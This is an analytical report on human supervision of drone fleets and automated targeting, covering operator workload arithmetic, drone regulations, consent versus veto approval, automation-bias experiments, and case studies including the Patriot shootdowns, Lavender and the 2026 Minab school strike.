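ASSURE modelled one supervisor at a time and left teams for later work, but the queueing model suggests that sharing drones could shorten waits. When two operators supervise six drones each, a drone waits an average of 38 seconds for attention. If they share all twelve, and whoever is free takes the next call, the average wait drops to 15 seconds. Sharing helps because operators with separate drones are often in a position where one is idle while the other has a queue.

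Sharing drones between operators helps less when a failure affects every drone. If two operators with six drones each have five minutes, and each drone takes one minute to save, they can save ten of the twelve whether they share or not. If a storm affects only one operator's six drones, that operator can save five alone or all six with a colleague's help.

The gain holds only if both operators know all twelve flights equally well. The one who takes the call may need time to work out where the drone is and what it was doing, and 23 seconds of extra reading would cancel the gain. Each operator may also leave the watching to the other. It is therefore probably safer to give every drone a named operator and let colleagues take over only when that person has a queue, with the system showing clearly who has control. ASSURE lists such handovers among the topics that still need modelling.

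### The civil rules in December 2026

In the United States, Part 107 bars a person from operating more than one drone at a time without an FAA waiver. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the August 2025 proposal for Part 108 would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly no higher than 400 feet under an FAA permit or certificate.

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication to issue the final rule, so the deadline was 7 December 2026. In January, the FAA reopened the comment period to ask about the electronic signals aircraft use to detect each other. In the summer, the chief of staff at the Department of Transportation said the final text would be very close to the published one, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The federal review began on 10 July and was still unfinished in early December,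 Ryan reported.

The draft divides human responsibility between the operations supervisor and the flight coordinator described in the first section. The Department of Transportation calls the proposed regulations "performance-based", which generally means they set the required result and leave the method to the organisation. Neither the draft's abstract nor the short summary in FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) mentions a maximum number of drones per person. An organisation should not base its staffing on the draft, and if the final rule sets no number, the organisation will have to justify its own.

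Other countries also leave much to the organisation. *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) compares the rules on fatigue, training and workload in several jurisdictions and lists no limit on drones per person for any of them. In the European Union, organisations assess riskier operations with a method called SORA. The EU's aviation safety agency added the latest version to its published rules in June 2026. SORA sets objectives for the training and condition of the remote crew, but national authorities and organisations largely decide what meets them. The United Kingdom's regulator promotes a checklist on which pilots rate their own illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and eating. The checklist may keep a tired pilot from flying, but it doesn't help an organisation decide whether 20 drones are too many for one person.

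Australia's regulator lets organisations adapt its fatigue guidance for crewed aircraft. It also plans to publish acceptable industry standards for highly automated drones between 2026 and 2031, according to Marchbank. Those standards could give more detail on how to divide work between aircraft and operator, but companies are already deciding this.

### What the FAA has authorised

The highest limit in the FAA's waivers to Wing, a drone delivery company, is 50 drones per pilot, but its conditions make it a poor guide to deliveries over a town.

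The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) allowed one Wing pilot to operate up to 50 small drones until May 2025. Flights had to take place by day, over a site with restricted access or a sparsely populated area, and with at least one visual observer. Wing also had to plan the routes so that a fault could not spread from one drone to others. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) kept the limit of 50 until 31 August 2025, but only in areas closed to everyone not taking part. Each drone needed its own system to end the flight safely inside the area if the control system failed, and the ground station had to warn the pilot of lost links and of drones leaving their boundaries.

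The number was much smaller for heavier drones. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) allows Hylio, a Texas company that makes crop-spraying drones, to have one pilot fly up to three drones at once without a visual observer, each weighing more than 55 pounds. Hylio's limit of 3 and Wing's limit of 50 reflect different aircraft, sites and safeguards, so the gap does not mean that Wing's pilots can pay attention to 16 times as many things.

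Wing's conditions deal well with a fault that starts in one drone, because separate routes and shutdown systems keep it from bringing down the rest. They do less about a gust of wind or a software error that affects all 50 drones independently. In those cases, the main protection is the closed site, since anyone a falling drone hits should have agreed to be there.

A limit of 50 also leaves little time for each flight. ASSURE modelled deliveries as taking at most 20 minutes. An operator with 50 such flights in the air at all times has an average of at most 24 seconds for each, including time spent on problems. Nobody can properly check a route, a battery and a camera picture in that time, so the operator is supervising a system that selects which flights need attention.

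### What to leave to the aircraft

Urgent safety functions are better placed on board, because an operator who supervises more drones has less time for each one. A drone that can find a clear place and land by itself does not have to wait for the operator, and every drone added to the fleet brings the same ability. Regulators already accept part of this argument. The FAA (2024) allowed Wing and Zipline, a competing delivery company, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, using traffic-management software to share flight plans and keep their drones apart, which operators could not do by telephone for long.

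The person would then have fewer duties and could do them better. Devries, the drone manager whom Marchbank quotes, expects that a pilot with many aircraft may become something like an air traffic controller. The drone operator is in a weaker position, though, because a controller directs aircraft that each have a pilot. When an engine fails, the pilot flies the aircraft while the controller keeps other traffic out of the way. A drone operator can work like a controller only if the drone can do the pilot's job.

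The main argument for keeping a person able to intervene in each flight is that safety functions can fail together. The drones in a fleet usually run the same software. If the emergency landing relies on the same satellite signal as normal navigation, losing the signal disables both, and having more drones does not protect against this. A person may also know things that onboard sensors cannot detect, for example that a school is holding a sports day on the field chosen for emergency landings.

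But an operator with a separate "land now" button for every drone does not necessarily have time to press them all. In the example with the lost navigation signal, the operator has 20 buttons but time for only 5 decisions. A single command to many drones, such as stopping all launches or landing every drone that is north of the river, takes the operator no longer for 50 drones than for one. The drones must still be able to carry out the command. A mistaken command would also affect all of them, so the system should show which drones it will reach before the operator confirms it.

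Organisations can use this reasoning to set a limit. If a fraction *a* of the drones deals with a fleet-wide failure unaided, the operator has to help the other *N*(1 − *a*) before the deadline, so

*N* ≤ *D*/((1 − *a*) × *IT*)

If an operator has 5 minutes to respond to a failure and each drone that needs help takes 1 minute, the operator can help five drones. One person can therefore supervise 20 drones if at least 75 per cent of them can manage without help, and 50 if at least 90 per cent can. The organisation should also work out the limit for ordinary calls for help, which come at random, and use the lower of the two limits. The 5 minutes has to include the time the operator takes to notice the failure, which was by far the longest wait in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

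The number of drones one person may supervise then depends on *a*, the share that land safely without human help when a fault affects the whole fleet. A record of successful landings by single drones cannot establish this share, so the organisation has to test the fleet with the shared fault present. For instance, it could cut the navigation signal to every drone at once over an empty site and count how many land safely before anyone touches the controls.

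## Designing the approval of an attack

A drone can cruise for minutes without anyone's attention, but a person needs time to consider each proposed attack for their approval to be meaningful. By the time the operator sees an approve button, software and other people have already made most of the judgements behind the proposal. Which of those judgements the operator can still check depends on when the organisation asks for approval and what it shows on the screen.

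### From detection to strike

| Step | What the system does | What a person may be asked to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks an object in the sensor feed | Usually nothing |
| Identification | Labels the object, for example as a rocket launcher | Identity: do other sources agree with the label? |
| Surroundings | Gives coordinates, lists nearby buildings | Identity and lawfulness: who else is there, and is the site protected? |
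| Assessment | Estimates the damage | Lawfulness: is this a military target, and would civilian harm be excessive for the advantage gained? |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes a weapon and an aircraft | Lawfulness: would another weapon or another hour do less harm? |
| Release | Waits for consent, or counts down | Timing: is all of this still true? |
| Final approach | Guides the weapon | Timing: has anyone walked into the picture? |

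Armed forces spread these checks over several people, so the person who gives the final approval may have made none of the earlier ones.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, mapped a similar sequence for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was designing so that a controller could redirect it in flight. A decision ladder sets out each step of reasoning in a decision and what the decision-maker knows after it, whether a person or a computer does the reasoning. If software goes straight from "new target" to "use this missile", the controller skips several steps and misses the information they would have provided.

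The Navy expected to have up to 128 missiles in the air during one strike. Finding those with enough fuel and the right warhead follows fixed rules, so Cummings and Guerlain were content to automate it. Choosing the best of them was different, because the controller might have information that the software lacked, for instance that a second target would probably appear soon or that one missile's communications were failing.

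In an experiment on this choice, 64 engineering students picked missiles from a printed table, either with or without the computer's suggestions marked on it. The researchers concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could lead to automation bias, and they kept the automation of retargeting decisions to a minimum. Using a printed sheet is very different from working in a control room, so the ladder of steps is probably more useful than the experiment. An organisation can review its own list of steps and mark the questions that the approving operator would still be able to answer.

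### Consent and veto

A consent procedure keeps a human in the loop, so the system attacks only if the operator approves. A veto procedure puts the human on the loop with a deadline, and the system attacks when the time runs out unless the operator objects. The two procedures are adjacent levels on the ten-level scale of automation that Cummings and Guerlain used, but if the operator does not respond, the attack goes ahead only under the veto procedure.

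Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. The operator has time to review a representative sample of 400, and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the right ones in that sample.

| Procedure | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 324 | 16 | 576 |
| Veto | 864 | 76 | 36 |
| Software alone | 900 | 100 | 0 |

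With the same skill and effort, the operator lets through almost five times as many wrong attacks under the veto procedure as under the consent procedure. But the consent procedure leaves 576 valid targets untouched, and a commander who sees that number will press the operator to go faster. If the operator responds by approving the other 600 attacks unread, the results are exactly those of the veto procedure, although the organisation can still say that a person approved every attack.

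A veto also works only if the operator notices the countdown. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, problems that operators overlooked went unattended, on average, for almost nine times the 30 seconds allowed for a veto. An operator that slow to notice a pending attack would miss the chance to veto it. A broken radio link would also prevent a veto, so a system for attacking people or buildings should cancel the countdown if the link fails or the operator has not recently responded.

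Human approval is harder to justify when the targets are drones flying towards a town. The Cipher Brief points out that in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can cause more deaths than it prevents. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive permits weapons to select and engage targets under human supervision in such urgent defence, particularly of fixed installations, ships and vehicles. The Cipher Brief article recommends reserving human consent for slow, high-stakes decisions, and asks the armed forces to state, for each type of mission, what role people have in the decision and what is lost by giving them that role. This is sensible as long as the armed forces don't stretch "urgent defence" to cover attacks that could wait.

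### What people do with wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate.

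According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag (*omission errors*), while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of them. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions (*commission errors*), although the gauges showed that these were wrong.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same work, Skitka adds that students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 per cent of events, compared with 84 per cent for those without it, because the aid was right most of the time. They put its accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was 94, so overestimating the aid can't explain their errors. The students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, which is a worrying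 attitude in someone whose job is to check the machine.

People who know the right procedure don't always follow it. In a related simulation that Aviation Today describes, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message after the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, though they later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

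*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came closer to an attack decision. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed with them at random in half of the trials.

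| | University laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants hardly ever changed their answer when the robot agreed with them. When it disagreed, its physical presence had no effect on how often they switched to its answer, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect. Even with a simple text box in place of the robot, people changed their minds in 65 per cent of disagreements.

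This looks like reckless deference, but given what the participants believed, much of it was reasonable. In the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a participant is right 65 per cent of the time and thinks that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right would be

(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 68%

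so the participant ought to switch. The mistake was to credit the robot with an accuracy that nobody had demonstrated. Participants never learned whether an answer had been correct, so they could not discover the mistake, and an operator who seldom hears what a strike actually hit is in a similar position. They also had nothing to look at again, whereas an operator with live video may do better.

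In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which they could check against the aircraft's shape, and they changed their answer in 23 per cent of trials. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted their first answer only about half of the time, and they may have changed their answer in nearly half of those cases.

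The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators more inclined to follow its advice. However, the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and experience, and didn't test the effect of training. Switching also includes accepting good advice, so the lower figure for the most experienced people doesn't prove that they had better judgement.

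People may resist a machine more when it gives moral advice than when it makes a factual claim. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none reported following the robot blindly. But in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, where participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group, essentially nobody chose person C unaided, and 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had. An operator could dispute the software's advice on whether a strike is justified but accept without question its claim about who is in the targeted house.

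### Rejecting good advice

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own.

In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task from the nine-country survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for skill at the task and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while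 the comparison group made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets took theirs outside combat, for a small amount of course credit. The experiment also didn't measure omission errors.

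Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected good advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that this error was much more common than following bad advice. That comparison is doubtful because the count seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and so had nothing to change. They count 516 such trials for the cadets, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

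A rough correction is to assume that cadets began with the right answer 77 per cent of the time, as they did during practice. About half of the 516 trials, or 258, would have had good advice. It would have contradicted the cadets in about 59 of these, and they changed their answer in 29, so they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. Bad advice would have contradicted them in about 199 trials, and they changed their answer in 20. If cadets are also counted as accepting bad advice when it matched their own mistake, they rejected about 69 per cent of all bad advice and 12 per cent of all good advice.

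Whether such a person improves the results depends on how good the software is. If it is right on 950 of 1,000 targets, someone who judges like the cadets would stop about 35 of the 50 wrong attacks and 110 of the 950 right ones. The share of correct decisions would fall from 95 to about 87 per cent. More generally, let *p* be the share of the software's proposals that are right, *v* the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects and *r* the share of right ones. If a wrong attack is *k* times as harmful as missing a valid target, the operator's rejections do more good than harm when

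*k*(1 − *p*)*v* > *pr*

The cadets rejected bad advice about six times as readily as good advice. If a wrong attack is as bad as a missed target (*k* = 1), their review would improve the results of software that is right less than about 86 per cent of the time and worsen the results of more accurate software. At 95 per cent accuracy, their review would still help if a wrong attack were more than about three times as bad as a missed target. Many people would put the ratio far higher when the wrong target is a family, but it cannot be calculated. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* similarly stresses that the degree of automation is a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one.

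The ratio is also a reason to treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Anyone in the sequence should be able to stop an attack that the software proposes, since the usual result is a delay. Overruling software that identifies an aircraft as civilian, as the Vincennes crew did, should require a second person with separate evidence, unless the danger leaves no time for one.

### What fits into 86 seconds

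*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. A single team reviewing those targets one after another over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, while ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. Reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they reject one in five, 1,000 strikes require 1,250 reviews, and the single team has about 69 seconds for each.

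These figures are averages, not measurements of how long anyone took to review a target. A force that plans a campaign can review its first targets weeks ahead, and the average is then a poor guide to how carefully it reviewed them.

An independent check needs more than a glance. Suppose a team takes 2 minutes to find the object in the imagery, 5 to look for newer or separate evidence, 3 to establish who lives and works nearby, 5 to weigh the expected harm and the alternatives, and 1 to record its reasons. These times are assumptions, and a difficult case in a city could take hours. At 16 minutes each, 1,000 targets require 16,000 minutes of work. If the teams should not be busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the limit used earlier for operators with several drones, the number needed on duty throughout the day is

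16,000 / (1,440 × 0.7) ≈ 16

or 48 teams in three eight-hour shifts. Ten teams on duty could check about 630 targets a day. If the organisation insists on 1,000, they have about 10 minutes for each and must leave something out.

Reviewing targets in advance reduces the rush, but the evidence can go out of date. Keating reports that outdated data probably led to the strike on an Iranian school that same day. Targets approved earlier need a shorter second check for changes just before release. At 3 minutes each, three teams on duty could check 1,000 targets, if someone has collected new information for them to review.

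Faster software doesn't reduce the reviewers' workload. Even systems that leave the final decision to people can vastly increase the number of potential targets, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Someone in the organisation has to decide how many of these targets to send for approval.

### Building the check into the procedure

A common proposal is to have operators judge the evidence before they see the software's answer. Holbrook's participants did this and still usually changed their answer when the software disagreed, so a first judgement offers little protection if the same person can revise it a moment later. It is mainly useful because it leaves a record of the disagreement. If the two answers differ, the system could hold the attack and pass the evidence to a second reviewer who has seen neither.

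Holbrook and colleagues suggest two related measures: delaying the advice to allow time for deliberation, and showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but it involved planning healthy meals rather than approving attacks.

Even an operator who judges a target before seeing the software's recommendation may not be fully independent of the software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased aid kept making its errors when they no longer had it. If this also happens with targeting software, reviewers who use it every day may make the same errors it does, so the second reviewer should be someone who doesn't use it every day.

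Reminders to verify seem to have little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flying task alone or in pairs, and for half of them the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction. Neither the word nor the partner made a significant difference to omission or commission errors. Telling students they must verify did not help significantly either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, but that is a matter for training. An "I have checked this" box on an approval screen will probably do no better than the reminders. Asking the operator how many people are visible in the courtyard is more promising, for the same reason as the landmark question for quiet watches.

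The pilots who shut down a healthy engine could have checked five other indicators, so it is not enough for contrary evidence to be available somewhere. The approval screen should show it beside the recommendation, such as a lack of heat from the supposed launcher's engine or a playground on the latest map. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that designs work best when they make people question and verify the output, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. If the software that proposed the target also selects the evidence against it, it may leave out whatever it failed to recognise.

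The screen should also show the age of each item, since a sharp photograph looks equally convincing whether it is three hours or three years old. Palantir, which makes the software, upgraded it after the school strike to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Keating. This may catch a conflict between two records, but it can't reveal a change that nobody recorded. An approval could therefore expire after a set time and require new evidence to be renewed. The right period depends on the target, and would be shorter for a vehicle than for a bridge because a vehicle can move.

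Using several sources to check a proposed attack helps only if the sources tend to be wrong in different cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. If a reviewer who watches the same video as the software makes the same mistake in 60 per cent of those cases, the reviewer approves 30 wrong attacks. With a different source that misleads the reviewer in only 10 per cent of those cases, the number falls to 5. Three reports that all come from one old database entry count as a single source, so the system should show where each report came from as well as how many agree.

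All of these measures take time, so the pace of proposals needs a limit to keep teams from rushing. The system could release a new proposal only when a team is free, and discard any that expire while waiting. A minimum viewing time is easier to program but weaker, because an operator can sit through it without looking. With ten teams and a 16-minute check, the limit is about 630 proposals a day, and a commander who wants more has to add teams or openly decide which questions to cut from the check.

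## What combat records show about operator oversight

The best-documented oversight failures in combat involve Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. Patriot is not a drone, but its operators supervise software that identifies targets and can fire at them. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's consent to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

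### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

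The crew had very little information that could have made them doubt the classification. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air traffic.

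The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is risky for people who believe a missile is a minute away. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The American investigation found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

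### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people a second look at each target. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed. (John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.)

Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the supposed missile, found nothing there and locked on to the F/A-18.

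An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain it had hit an aircraft. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, much like the airliner crews who entered the right number in the wrong descent mode. Looking harder at the false track would not have revealed what the order was about to do, but a "fire now?" prompt on the console might have.

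### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, so Patriot and its crews spared friendly aircraft on more than 99.99 per cent of flights. Of the 11 times they fired at something, however, they were wrong twice, or 18 per cent of the time. (With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent.)

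As with the alarms discussed earlier, the two percentages differ so much because real threats were rare. With nine missiles among 41,000 sorties, software that misclassified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile would have reported as many false missiles as real ones. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to question a single track that no other source confirmed. But the Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises and no one had fixed it, and that US air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed.

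*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and operators' training did not include a warning about it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' skill at keeping track of all the aircraft around them.

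This confidence built up gradually. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few other objects it could hit. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was so pleased that it reduced the training and experience level of its crews. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the argument, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews learned to trust the system.

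The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He saw a lack of vigilance, and the project took the name Patriot Vigilance. Inattention does not explain the Tornado case very well, because the crew noticed the track, challenged it and fired within about a minute. Their error was closer to automation bias, although they had little evidence to neglect beyond what the system showed them. Hawley cautioned against blaming operators too much for decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

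*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes accidents including the Patriot shootdowns to an even earlier cause, the way armed forces buy and develop software. It also discusses the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The two explanations of the Patriot shootdowns are compatible, since crews trained to be sceptical would still have needed software that gave them a way to check.

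After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force first responded by barring Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the order was never tested. The Army later added checks to the firing decision and accepted that the system could be wrong, but crews in tests of newer software still made the same kind of mistake.

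### The Navy's different habit

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships as Patriot, and also has semi-automatic and automatic modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the two to show how an organisation shapes its operators' trust in automation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty.

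According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the mistaken target, so human approval did not save the aircraft. The system's mode seems to matter less than whether the organisation expects operators to disagree with the software.

But the comparison does not establish that the Navy's approach is safer. In 1988 an Aegis crew shot down the Iranian airliner described in the previous section, killing almost a hundred times as many people as Patriot did in 2003. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending when Aegis correctly showed it climbing. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had intelligence suggesting an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before. The manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, so it may reflect lessons from the shootdown rather than what the crew had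 been taught. It also requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it gives no correct IFF reply, and a crew following that rule would have treated the Tornado as an enemy too.

A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system could have shot at, and how often a person stopped it. The report includes neither figure. The evidence does show that operators of almost identical machines can have quite different habits of checking, so an organisation has some choice over how its operators check.

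### Lavender

The public record on Israel's Lavender system in Gaza consists of journalists' accounts and official denials, with no inquiry like those into Patriot. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence personnel, reported that Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, whom the military could then bomb. As Keating recounts, the sources described people acting as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

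The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither side has published records that would let outsiders measure how long the reviews took or how many targets reviewers rejected.

If the magazine's account is right, the review could have caught very few errors. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and 95 of those 100 are men. Checking only the target's sex would catch 5 of the 100 errors. Spending longer on that check would not help, because a target's sex doesn't distinguish a militant from a man with a similar name. The check proposed in the previous section took 16 minutes, 48 times as long as this review.

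Calling this complacency in the individual officers would also be wrong without knowing how much checking the military required of them. If the procedure required no more than 20 seconds, the people who wrote it are responsible. The 10 per cent figure covers only mistaken identity, not bystanders killed in attacks on correctly identified militants. Those deaths depend on the choice of weapon and place and on how many civilian deaths a commander will accept.

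### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound.

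US forces were using Palantir's Maven, which combines data from many military and intelligence sources and speeds up target processing. People chose and approved the targets. A Pentagon official quoted by NDTV in June said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and nothing published about Minab contradicts this.

Evidence that the building was a school had existed for years. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls separating the building from the compound by 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. People reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database.

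Anonymous officials have given two accounts of what went wrong in 2026. In September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that the demand for a huge opening attack had shortened the time for checking targets, and that staff had relied too much on AI tools. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which draws on a Washington Post report, says that some at Central Command apparently expected Maven to spot old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not, but there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it.

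In July, however, CNN had cited sources who said that the targeting platform did warn that records were out of date and needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set those warnings aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). "It was obviously old info," one source said. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. Two sources gave "expediency" as the commanders' reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

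Both accounts may be true of different people. Staff who assumed that Maven would catch old data may have shown automation bias or complacency, but confirming this would require knowing what they checked and what they could see. Commanders who read a warning and went ahead anyway knowingly risked other people's lives to save time, and better monitoring would not have changed that decision. No published source establishes that complacency caused the strike.

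Aydogan reports that the Central Command team for preventing civilian harm, whose job was to question such targets, had shrunk from ten people to one, although some replacements came later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the civilian protection units never reviewed the site.

Palantir added a recheck after the strike, and some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps, according to NDTV. That comparison would have taken seconds and could have revealed the school if the map marked it. But if CNN's account is right, the commanders already had a warning. A new warning will protect people only if the system holds the target until somebody verifies it again and any commander who overrides the hold has to sign for it.

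The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March, and members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter remained under investigation. The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The satellite images and the deaths are well documented, but the explanation of how the target was approved still depends on unnamed officials.

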